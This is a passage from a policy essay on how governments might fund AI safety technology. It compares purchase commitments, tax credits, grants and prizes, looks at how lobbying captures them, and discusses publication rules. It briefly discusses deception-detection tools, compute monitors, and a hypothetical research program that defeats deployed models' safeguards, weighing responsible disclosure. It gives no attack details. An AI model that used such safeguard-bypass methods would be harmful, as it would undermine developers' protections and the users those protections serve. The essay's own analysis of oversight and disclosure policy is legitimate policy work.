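Secure hardware is probably the easiest safety technology to buy this way. CHERI, a British technology, builds security into the processor and can prevent whole classes of attacks on a computer's memory. A government could promise to pay a fixed sum on top of the price of each AI server that used it. The servers would also be useful for ordinary cybersecurity, so they would still have a market after the payments ended.

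Verification devices fit the original vaccine model well. They cost money to manufacture, and governments would probably be the main customers, which makes hold-up likely. They would be most useful under an international agreement to limit AI training, because countries that distrust each other would need a way to check compliance. Demand would therefore depend on diplomacy. If a company thinks an agreement has only a 50 percent chance, and the contract pays only for devices that customers buy, the $200 million needed for success becomes $400 million. Governments could avoid this by guaranteeing to buy the devices with or without an agreement, but they might then buy devices they have no use for.

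Evaluators have less need for an advance commitment because their main asset is their staff, who can work for another client if a government offers too little. The hold-up problem is worse for an expensive specialised laboratory that only one agency would use. In most cases, an ordinary contract for several years of evaluations would give an evaluator enough security to hire people.

The top-up system doesn't work for findings and methods. Suppose a researcher discovers a training method that makes models less likely to deceive people. Once she publishes it, every developer can use it without buying it, so there are no sales to top up. She could keep it secret and charge for licences, but then some developers would go without. A government that wanted every developer to use the method would pay her a one-time prize to publish it.

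Software falls between these cases. Copying a monitoring tool costs almost nothing, but someone has to maintain it, adapt it to new models and investigate its warnings. A government could pay for these services as customers use them. It shouldn't pay a large top-up for each copy. If the government added $2,000 to every $100 licence, a supplier could secretly pay a customer $500 to buy a licence the customer didn't need, and both would profit. Checking that customers use the software and requiring them to pay a larger share of the price would help prevent this.

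### Few customers and fast-changing models

The vaccine scheme covered 73 countries, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models. A supplier that could sell its tool to only five developers would need $40 million from each to earn the $200 million in the example. A government could supply most of that through top-ups, but losing one developer would still cost the supplier a fifth of its revenue. Products that banks, hospitals and cloud companies can also use are less risky for the supplier.

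Frontier developers may also build their own tools, since they may not want outside software in their systems. In the chip monitor example, suppose developers make their own devices for 40 percent of the market. The start-up can then sell only 60,000, so the top-up has to rise from $2,000 to $3,333 for it to break even. The government could let developers compete for the top-ups if they agreed to sell their devices to others. Paying them for devices they use themselves would mostly subsidise work they already planned. But a developer's own monitor is a poor way to check on that developer, so a law requiring independent monitoring could protect the market.

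AI models also change much faster than bacteria do. If a government promised in January 2027 to buy a tool that could detect deception in that month's models, it might be legally required to buy an obsolete tool two years later.

It could instead require the tool to work on the leading models at the time of delivery. That would protect the public from buying an obsolete product, but the company would not know in advance which models the tool had to work on. If this cut its chance of success from 30 to 20 percent, the reward would have to rise to $300 million, as in the earlier table. Giving the judge power to update the specification would have a similar effect, because investors may fear that the judge will keep making it harder to meet. Choosing products whose purpose changes slowly seems more sensible. A device that records how much computing a chip does might stay useful through several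 generations of models, though it would need redesigning for new chips.

### Has any government made such a promise?

No government appears to have made an advance market commitment for AI safety technology. The closest example is a British commitment to buy AI chips, which the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised from £100 million to £150 million. Suppliers must produce new chips that outperform the best available hardware at running AI models, according to the government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. This target rises as the available hardware improves. The government planned to award the money in summer 2026 but doesn't appear to have announced a winner. It expects the chips to go into service in early 2028.

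The commitment pays for performance, not safety. The same plan includes an £18 million hardware security programme, but that is push funding for research and development.

Britain also has a scheme to buy new technology from AI start-ups, and one of its first four competitions is for ways to test the security of AI agents. Companies can receive upfront payments and keep the intellectual property they create, according to Eastern Eye's *British AI start-ups are being offered a route into government*. This makes the scheme closer to a research contract than to a promise to buy a finished product. The government announced the first two winners on 2 December 2026, in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. One contract is for military AI systems and the other is for cheaper computing, so neither covers agent testing. LBC's *British AI firms handed first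 contracts in £180m government scheme* puts their combined value at £5.1 million.

*Pulling on AI safety with money*, written for an essay contest about how to run the OpenAI Foundation, is more ambitious. It proposes spending a few million dollars on deciding which results to buy, then committing billions to buying them. Safety experts would estimate what each result was worth, perhaps by dividing play money between goals. Lawyers and economists would work out which goals a contract could cover. The essay suggests, purely as an illustration, $1.2 billion for automatically tracing the circuits inside a model.

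Most of the essay concerns prizes rather than purchases, and no funder has committed money to the plan. Spending heavily on design makes sense, since a badly written promise could waste far more than a few million dollars. But some of the proposed goals would be hard to enforce. One is a cheap security measure that independent forecasters judge to reduce the risk of model theft by a given percentage. A company might build exactly what the government wanted and lose its payment because the forecasters had become more pessimistic about hackers.

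A reader objected in a comment that many alignment problems have no reliable measure of success, and that AI systems may already be able to work on those that do. The author replied that AI systems are weakest where people can specify the final result but don't know how to reach it, and suggested formal verification as a possible target. If the reader is right, a government that promises a large sum could overpay for work that AI will soon make cheap. It could limit this risk by lowering its offer each year for companies that haven't yet signed up, while keeping the same terms for those that have.

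A first commitment could be much smaller than the essay proposes. Britain plans to spend £400 million on specialised chips for its new AI supercomputer, and it could promise to buy security or monitoring devices for the same machine. An extra tenth of that sum, £40 million, would be well short of the $200 million in the example. But a company that already had a prototype might need only $10 million to finish it, with an 80 percent chance of success. It would break even on average if success brought in $12.5 million after production costs, which one government could afford to promise.

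## Which instrument is most open to lobbying and capture?

If Britain promised to buy £40 million of monitoring devices for its supercomputer, every possible supplier would have a reason to contact the officials writing the specification. A company whose monitor sits inside the processor might tell them that separate devices are too easy to remove. The company might be right, and officials who ignored it could buy something useless. But they may not be able to tell whether such advice serves the public or only the company.

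| Instrument | What interested parties would try to influence | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | The definition of qualifying work, and each renewal | A developer gets reliability research added to the definition and claims for improving its chatbot |
| Grant | Earmarks, the choice of topics and the choice of reviewers | A university asks its senator for $5 million for a safety centre that no expert has assessed |
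| Prize | The measure of success and the choice of judges | A company sponsors a contest with a test its own product already passes |
| Advance market commitment | The specification | A chipmaker persuades officials to require a feature it has patented |

### The campaign for the research credit

By early 2015, the general research credit had expired eight times and Congress had extended it 16 times (Rao 2015, *Ending the R&D Tax Credit Stalemate*). Every expiry gave companies a reason to lobby. Gural and Clemente (2014), in *Corporate Lobbying on Tax Extenders and the "GE Loophole"*, found that between January 2011 and September 2013, 373 companies and trade associations used 1,359 lobbyists who reported working on a package of 55 temporary tax breaks that included the credit. That was more than 21 lobbyists for each member of the two committees that write tax law. More than half of the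 lobbyists had worked for Congress or the executive branch.

Most of these lobbyists represented companies that wanted several tax breaks, so the count doesn't measure how much lobbying was for the research credit. The R&D Credit Coalition, which existed to defend the credit, had only 11 lobbyists and spent $960,000. Gural and Clemente also worked for a campaign group that opposed many of the tax breaks.

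Heavy lobbying doesn't prove that a policy is bad, since companies and the public can both gain from the same tax credit. *Congress Needs to Pass Tax Extenders That Encourage Investment and Jobs* (2015), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, defended the research credit on the usual ground that companies can't capture all the benefits of their research.

Companies also organised around the credit's details. ProPublica's *Lobbying by R&D Alternative Simplified Credit Coalition* lists the bills on which a second coalition, named after the credit's simplified formula, lobbied. After Congress made the credit permanent, companies went on to lobby for the right to deduct research costs immediately. Many of their letters to Congress didn't mention the billions they already received through the credit, according to Americans for Tax Fairness' *The Research Expensing Tax Deduction vs. The Research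 Tax Credit*.

### OpenAI and the chip factory credit

In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to work with Congress on extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, AI server production and parts for the electricity grid. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) puts the credit at 35 percent of the investment, while Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit* gives 25 percent.

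An existing 35 percent credit would be worth $3.5 billion on a $10 billion data centre if the whole cost qualified. A 25 percent safety credit would have paid Anthropic very roughly $90 million for half a year of safety computing. A developer could therefore gain much more from a wider definition in an existing credit than from a new safety credit.

OpenAI presented its request as a matter of national interest. Its letter (OpenAI (2025)) contrasts the 429 gigawatts of power capacity that China added in 2024 with the United States' 51. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the request in November and said that rebuilding American industry would help everyone in the field, according to Business Day's *OpenAI's Altman pushes US for wider Chips Act credit* (2025). Although the proposal would have helped OpenAI's competitors too, an industry can capture a credit even if no single company does.

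Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that taxpayers could carry the risk while executives and investors took the gains. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she asked the White House for the dates, participants and summaries of any meetings with AI companies about such support. Congress had defined the credit's scope, so extending it would probably have required a new law. Opponents could therefore see and contest the request more easily than a quiet change in how the tax authority interpreted an existing definition.

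### What did universities get for lobbying?

An earmark is a line in a spending law that gives money to a named recipient, who doesn't have to compete for it. Earmarks for American universities grew rapidly after Tufts hired two lobbyists in the late 1970s to find money for a nutrition centre. By 2001 they had risen from less than $17 million a year to nearly $1.7 billion, close to 10 percent of federal funding for academic research.

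These figures come from *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2002). The study compared lobbying spending with earmarks received at 2,382 institutions from 1997 to 1999, adjusting for research rankings, enrolment, medical schools and the characteristics of local voters and legislators. Universities suit such a study because the law bars them from funding political campaigns, so lobbying is almost their only way to influence Congress.

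The institutions that lobbied spent an average of about $126,000 a year on it and received $1.92 million in earmarks. But the return was close to zero unless they had a senator or representative on the Senate or House Appropriations Committee, which write spending bills. A dollar of lobbying brought in about $11 to $17 in most estimates for institutions with a senator on the Senate committee, and $20 to $36 in the main estimates for those with a representative on the House committee.

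In the published version, de Figueiredo and Silverman (2006) estimate that a 10 percent increase in lobbying raised earmarks by 2.8 percent for universities represented on the House committee and 3.5 percent for those represented on the Senate committee. For a university with the average figures above, an extra $12,600 of lobbying would bring in $54,000 to $67,000. That is four or five dollars for each extra dollar spent, which is below the average return but still very good.

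An AI safety centre in the right district could therefore get millions through an earmark without persuading any expert that its research was worthwhile. Defenders of earmarks say that peer review concentrates money in a few elite universities whose scientists also fill the review boards. De Figueiredo and Silverman found that top research universities were less likely than others to receive earmarks. Perhaps those universities prefer competitions because they do well in them.

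Competitive grants are harder to steer towards a named recipient, but a company can still influence the topic. If a developer persuades an agency to call for research on factual accuracy, an impartial panel will choose the best proposals for work the developer already wanted done. This influence is harder to trace than an earmark because the developer doesn't receive the money.

OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project also raises the question of whether a donor can influence which research gets funded. OpenAI says the gift doesn't affect how the fund selects projects, and Business Today reports that a separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the gift. The fund's independent panel makes OpenAI's statement plausible, but the application rules also let each funder score proposals by its own criteria. AISI could publish those scores beside the panel's decisions so that outsiders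 could check OpenAI's statement, but this wouldn't show whether the fund had avoided research that might annoy a company it hoped would give again.

### A specification written around one aircraft

The best documented case of a specification fitted to one supplier comes from the US Air Force, which wanted new aerial refuelling tankers. In a law of January 2002, Congress authorised it to lease up to 100 Boeing 767s, but the Air Force didn't finish its requirements for a tanker until that October. The deal was worth $23.5 billion, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Pentagon report indicates Boeing investigation widening*.

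The Pentagon's auditors examined it in the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Boeing KC-767A Tanker Aircraft* (2004). They found that an Air Force official had directed that the requirements for the first 100 aircraft closely match a tanker Boeing was already building for Italy. This had several effects:

- The contract covered six of the seven capabilities that the Air Force itself had classed as essential. It left out the ability to exchange information with other military systems.
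- The Air Force had put off 65 other capabilities to later stages and had no plans to add 29 of them to these aircraft.
- The Air Force needed tankers that would last 40 years, but the Italian design had a service life of 20.

The first draft of the requirements mentioned features specific to the 767. A review board had them removed, but the requirements still fitted Boeing's aircraft. A government buying safety technology could make the same mistake by deleting a company's name from a specification but leaving its product's limitations in place. If the favoured company's monitor takes a day to detect a large training run, officials might require detection within a day, even though inspectors need a warning within an hour.

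The arrangement also weakened the government's position in negotiating the price. The Air Force treated the tanker as a commercial product, so Boeing didn't have to disclose its costs. The auditors calculated that long-term support for the aircraft should have cost about $1.2 billion less than proposed, with further one-off savings of $974 million.

The Air Force rejected most of the findings. It said it had followed the procedures Congress set and could add capabilities in stages. Boeing said its design met all the requirements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Watchdog Questions Boeing Deal*.

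The audit doesn't show that Boeing wrote the specification. But Boeing emails quoted in the watchdog group POGO's *Letter to Department of Defense Inspector General regarding expansion of inquiry* (2003) suggest that Darleen Druyun, an Air Force official, was working to get the deal through the bureaucracy. Boeing later hired her. CorpWatch reports that she and a Boeing executive, Michael Sears, went to prison for breaking conflict-of-interest law during the negotiations.

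An advance market commitment is supposed to be open to any company that meets the specification, but the tanker deal had only one possible supplier from the start. The case therefore shows how officials can fit a specification to a product, but we can't infer from it how often they would do so if rivals were watching.

### Can companies sponsor a fair prize?

There is less evidence of capture with prizes, perhaps because most have involved too little money to be worth lobbying over. The AI Grand Challenges Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would put more money at stake. It would let companies fund contests and private individuals judge them, but would forbid the director of the National Science Foundation to consider a company's support when choosing winners.

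This rule applies late in the process, so a company that offered money for a contest on detecting deception could still argue for a measure of success that suited its own detector, and then win fairly under that measure. The bill requires the director to seek public input on which challenges to run, so competitors could object to a bad one. A simple extra safeguard would be to accept company money only for the programme as a whole, or only after the foundation has published the test.

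In private contests, the Alignment Research Center and the AI Alignment Awards have already withheld prize money from insiders who submitted winning entries, though both organizers could still benefit from the insiders' ideas.

### Would strict conflict rules leave enough experts?

The strictest rule would exclude anyone with an interest in the outcome, but that might leave too few AI safety experts to review proposals. Suppose 100 people are qualified to review a fund's proposals, of whom 40 work for frontier developers, 30 have applied for the money and 30 have no stake in the outcome. If the fund wants three reviews for each of 101 finalists, those last 30 people would have to write about ten reviews each. They might also know the least about how developers train their newest models.

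A rule against hiring former employees of developers would protect an agency from divided loyalties, but the government would lose staff as well as reviewers, just as the American standards centre reportedly lost Collin Burns over his past work for Anthropic. The agency's remaining staff might be less able to recognise a self-serving specification.

Recusal is more precise, because it removes people only from decisions they have a stake in. In the example, the fund could exclude the 30 applicants, who would gain by giving their rivals low scores, and keep the 40 people from developers except when a proposal involved their employer. The 70 remaining reviewers would each need to write only four or five reviews. But recusal works badly when all developers share an interest. None of their employees is neutral about a study that might lead to stricter regulation, even if it tests another company's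 model.

A mixed panel could include developers' employees as a minority, but their influence could still exceed their share of the votes, since the mock NIH panels showed how strongly members can persuade each other during discussion. It may be better for them to give written technical advice, which the fund can publish, and leave the discussion and the vote to others. An engineer could then warn that a proposed experiment won't work on current models without helping to decide which critics of her employer get funded.

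### Do the other safeguards work?

**Disclosure** helps outsiders discover influence but doesn't necessarily reduce it. A 1995 law that made lobbyists report their spending made the earmark study possible. Yet universities' spending on lobbying grew from $23 million in 1998 to $62 million in 2003, according to Marginal Revolution's *Academic rent-seeking and direct appropriations* (2005).

The law also has a gap that matters for tax credits. Nagaraj, who uses smartphone movements to study unreported lobbying, points out that the law covers only a narrow list of officials at federal agencies, so companies may be able to lobby the IRS without reporting it. Congress could require the Treasury and the IRS to publicly disclose every meeting with a company about what counts as safety research.

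**Fixed formulas** remove officials' discretion over individual awards, but someone has to choose the formula. De Figueiredo and Silverman describe early federal grants for agricultural research that were based on a state's farm output, regardless of how promising the research was. A safety formula based on computing costs would similarly favour the largest developers. It would also give them one obvious target for lobbying, as the simplified research credit did.

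Sunset reviews can fail to check lobbying and can even encourage it. Gural and Clemente call the short-term tax breaks a gift to lobbyists, whose clients had to pay for a new campaign every year or two. If the tax breaks expired every ten years instead, lobbyists would have far fewer occasions to campaign.

Companies competing for a contract have a reason to look for bias in its specification. When the Air Force chose Northrop Grumman over Boeing to supply its tankers in 2008, Boeing protested. GAO upheld the protest and recommended that the Air Force reopen the bidding. An appeal like this can delay a purchase considerably, which is a drawback for safety technology that may soon be out of date. Competition also does little good if only one company can make the product.

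### Does the evidence support a ranking?

The evidence doesn't support a ranking of all four instruments because it isn't comparable. It consists of a count of lobbyists for the research credit, an estimated return per dollar for earmarks, and a single scandal for purchasing. It also over-represents influence that leaves records. An earmark names its recipient, but a company that gets a few helpful words into a definition may attract no attention.

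The evidence suggests that money is easiest to capture when a few people can send it to a recipient they already have in mind. That describes earmarks and the tanker lease, but not a grant competition with an independent panel or a purchase commitment that several companies could realistically win. An instrument's rules seem to matter more here than whether it is a grant or a purchase.

A safety credit would probably be easier to capture than the general research credit. Thousands of companies in different industries claim the general credit and want different things from it, while a handful of frontier developers would collect most of a safety credit. Those developers could fairly easily agree on a generous definition of safety research, and if total credits were uncapped, the public cost would grow with every activity they got added to it.

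## What should funded researchers have to publish or withhold?

Much of the value of subsidised safety research, such as the deception test in the three-project example, depends on whether other developers can use it. Publishing the research lets them use it and lets outsiders check the results.

Publishing some safety findings can do harm. Researchers have to attack a model's safeguards to test them, and a paper about a successful attack can show others how to repeat it. Other findings, such as a way to speed up training, help developers build more capable systems.

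A short delay before publishing a weakness in a safeguard is useful because a developer who has been warned can fix it first. Delaying publication of a faster training method only postpones its use, so a funder that worries about speeding up capability research should decide whether to pay for a project before it starts.

### What can each instrument require?

A grant gives the funder the most control, because both sides sign an agreement before the work begins. The agreement can require a plan for sharing data and a review of each paper before release. It can also require staged disclosure, in which affected developers hear about a flaw before the public does. A funder that pays monthly in arrears, as AISI does, can stop paying a researcher who ignores the terms, although it loses this power after the last payment.

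Americans for Responsible Innovation would make publication a condition of its proposed tax credit. Haykel argues that other developers would benefit from the findings and that outsiders could assess whether the credit was paying for meaningful research. He would let the Treasury and the IRS decide what counts as an acceptable publication.

If a tax credit required publication, a tax official might have to decide whether a paper is good enough to qualify. Suppose a developer claims a credit on $40 million of research and publishes eight pages with the central method blacked out for security. The official would need to understand the research to tell whether the redaction protects the public or the developer's lead over its rivals. The paper may also come out years after the claim, and the IRS normally has only three years after a return is filed to demand more tax. Congress could hold back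 part of the credit until the paper appears and have a technical agency approve the redactions.

A duty to publish can also discourage companies from doing the research. With a 25 percent credit, the filter in the three-project example earned the company only $5 million more than it cost. If publication let rivals copy the filter and reduced the company's earnings by $6 million, the company would lose $1 million on the project and drop it.

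A prize sponsor can refuse to pay until the winner releases the winning work, and DARPA had all seven finalists in its Cyber Challenge release their code. Other entrants usually don't have to publish anything, even if one had a better idea. The sponsor also has little control over what teams publish during the contest. It can disqualify a team that posts a dangerous attack online, but that wouldn't deter a team with no hope of winning.

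A government that buys a product may never learn how it works. Secrecy has some value for a device that monitors chips, since attackers would study a published design for gaps. But if the design is secret, outside experts can't look for those gaps either, and nobody could maintain the device if the supplier went bankrupt. The contract could require the supplier to deposit the design with a neutral third party, which would release it to the government if that happened.

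### Which rules apply in the United States?

American agencies generally push researchers to publish. A 2022 White House memorandum gave agencies until the end of 2025 to make papers from research they fund, and the data behind them, freely available on publication. NIH applied its version to papers accepted from July 2025. These rules do little to make researchers share findings that never become papers.

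National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985 and later administrations reaffirmed, limits the government's power to keep research results secret. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish and share, should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires secrecy, the government is supposed to classify the research.

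An official at the National Science Foundation who disliked a paper on defeating safeguards couldn't simply forbid its publication. Many American universities also refuse contracts that give a sponsor a veto over publication, partly because research done under them can lose its exemption from export controls. An agency would find it easier to ask for advance notice and a chance to comment.

These policies apply to research that agencies fund, so Congress would have to put any duty to publish or withhold into the law that created a tax credit.

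### What do AISI's grants require?

Recipients of AISI's grants own what they produce, but the other terms differ between programmes. Under AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), they must make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public and release any software under an open-source licence. They can agree different terms in writing with UK Research and Innovation, which helps run the programme, so a team that built a dangerous tool could ask to keep it private. AISI can suspend a grant if the project falls short of British guidance on "trusted research", which covers the risks of working with foreign partners.

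The Alignment Project relies more on a licence. The standard agreement from DSIT, AISI's parent department, lets the government use the results to support other projects, free of charge and with no time limit. "Use" includes publication, so officials could release a finding that the researcher had not published. The agreement also defines confidential information broadly enough to include findings from the funded work, which could give both sides a basis for keeping a dangerous result private.

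Recipients of Alignment Project grants must submit a final report. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists papers, code, experiments and prototypes among the acceptable products of a grant. Applicants must also explain how they will share their findings, and reviewers consider this when assessing applications.

Two of the department's grant terms could discourage researchers from publishing bad news. The department can end a grant at any time with 30 working days' notice, and it can demand its money back if an employee of the recipient brings the department into disrepute during the grant. A researcher who found that a safeguard the government relied on didn't work might worry about both. The department probably wouldn't punish accurate research, but it could remove the doubt by explicitly exempting it.

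Applicants can't negotiate these terms. The project's other funders may use different ones, so a researcher funded by a company could face different rules on publication. AISI could ask every partner to publish its agreement, so that outsiders could see whether a developer had any say over the release of findings about its own models.

### What can AI funders learn from biology?

Biologists have argued for much longer about research that could help an attacker. In 2011 two teams altered bird flu viruses so that they spread between ferrets. The American government's advisers asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed their minds after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. By the time the advisers made this request, the viruses already existed and one team had described its results at a conference.

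Current American policy focuses on which experiments get funded. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could seriously harm society. A project that only might have such a result can still get funding after several reviews.

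| Who reviews | What they do | When |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher | States in writing whether the project could fall under the policy | Before applying |
| A panel of at least five experts at the researcher's institution | Weighs risks and benefits with the researcher and helps write a safety plan | Before applying, and in more detail if an agency is considering the project |
| The funding agency | Checks the researcher's statement | While considering the proposal |
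| One independent body for the whole government | Recommends whether the project should go ahead | Within 90 days if practicable, or 30 days for urgent cases |
| Journal editors | Can apply stricter review if they choose | When they receive the paper |

Researchers have an interest in declaring their own work harmless, so the independent body can audit up to a quarter of these declarations each year. A researcher who deliberately makes a false declaration can lose up to five years of federal funding for life sciences. Members of the institution's panel and of the independent body must have no conflicts of interest.

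The policy also identifies dangerous work by what the research could lead to, whereas earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). This approach would suit AI better than a list of forbidden techniques, which would soon be out of date. An AI funder could also borrow the policy's threshold, under which a bad outcome counts only if experts think it has a non-trivial chance of happening.

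However, a broad test creates a lot of work. Institutions must check all their life sciences research, including projects that nobody thinks are risky, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). One critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill.

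Much of the delay in biology has come from stopping research before the new reviewers were ready. Universities had prepared for an earlier policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason to miss that deadline. The White House released the new policy on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late.

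Trump's order also suspended potentially dangerous federally funded research until agencies issue guidance and set up the reviews. The policy sets the deadline for guidance at 120 days in one section and 180 days in another, so it falls in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. If agencies take until November, a project suspended in May 2025 will have waited 18 months before its 90-day review can begin.

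AI safety research is mostly outside these rules. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy calls for monitoring AI in biology but doesn't ban using AI in hazardous projects. Purely computational research is exempt from the ban unless it involves certain foreign countries, institutions or people. A team could therefore test whether a model can design a more dangerous virus, as long as the team didn't plan to make the virus. An agency that funds such tests would need its own rules for what the team may publish.

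### Should a new method for finding flaws be public?

Suppose a university team uses a public grant to write a program that finds ways around the safeguards of deployed models. The program works on chatbots from five developers and on several open-weight models.

Supporters of openness would want the team to publish immediately, so that other researchers could check the result and developers the team had never heard of could test their own models. Attackers may have already found the method, in which case secrecy mainly stops defenders and customers from learning about it. Giving someone the power to hold back a paper would also invite lobbying, since a developer could describe an embarrassing finding as dangerous. AISI recommended that Alignment Project grants last four to six months, so a 90-day review would add at least 50% to the time a project takes.

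Supporters of review would point out that nobody can take back a published attack. Attackers can copy the program in an afternoon, while developers may need weeks to change their models. The team also wants credit for its discovery, so it may underestimate the danger. An independent expert might notice a harmful use the team missed.

Both sides have a point, but review helps here mainly by giving developers time to fix the flaw. Suppose the fix takes 30 days. If the team publishes immediately, attackers have a working method for all 30. If the team warns the developers privately and publishes after 30 days, attackers have the method before the fix only if they discover or steal it. If there is a 10 percent chance of that, and it happens on average halfway through, the expected exposure falls to 1.5 days. Even if attackers were certain to get the method halfway through, the exposure would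 be 15 days.

The wait needs a fixed end, because a developer that can delay publication by working slowly has little reason to hurry. Developers should get a warning but have no say in when the paper appears. During the same 30 days, the funder's technical staff could have ten working days to comment on a draft. If the staff didn't comment, the team could publish on schedule.

Open-weight models are harder to deal with because nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded. Attackers could still use the program on those copies after the 30 days. The team could publish its evidence and a test for the flaw, but give the program itself only to researchers the funder had vetted. A skilled attacker might rebuild it from the paper, but most people who want to misuse a model probably couldn't.

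Publishing openly seems the better default, with a short delay for working attacks on deployed systems and tighter limits on tools that would still be dangerous after the delay. Most safety research would need no delay. A theorem about training or a study of bank failures doesn't give anyone a working attack, and a funder can identify most projects like these when it makes the award.

If a developer had found the same method with the help of a tax credit, it could have fixed its own chatbot and published a heavily redacted paper. The other four developers might not have learned that their models had the same flaw. Before paying the credit, the government could require the developer to share the full method privately with the other four, even if the published paper stayed redacted.
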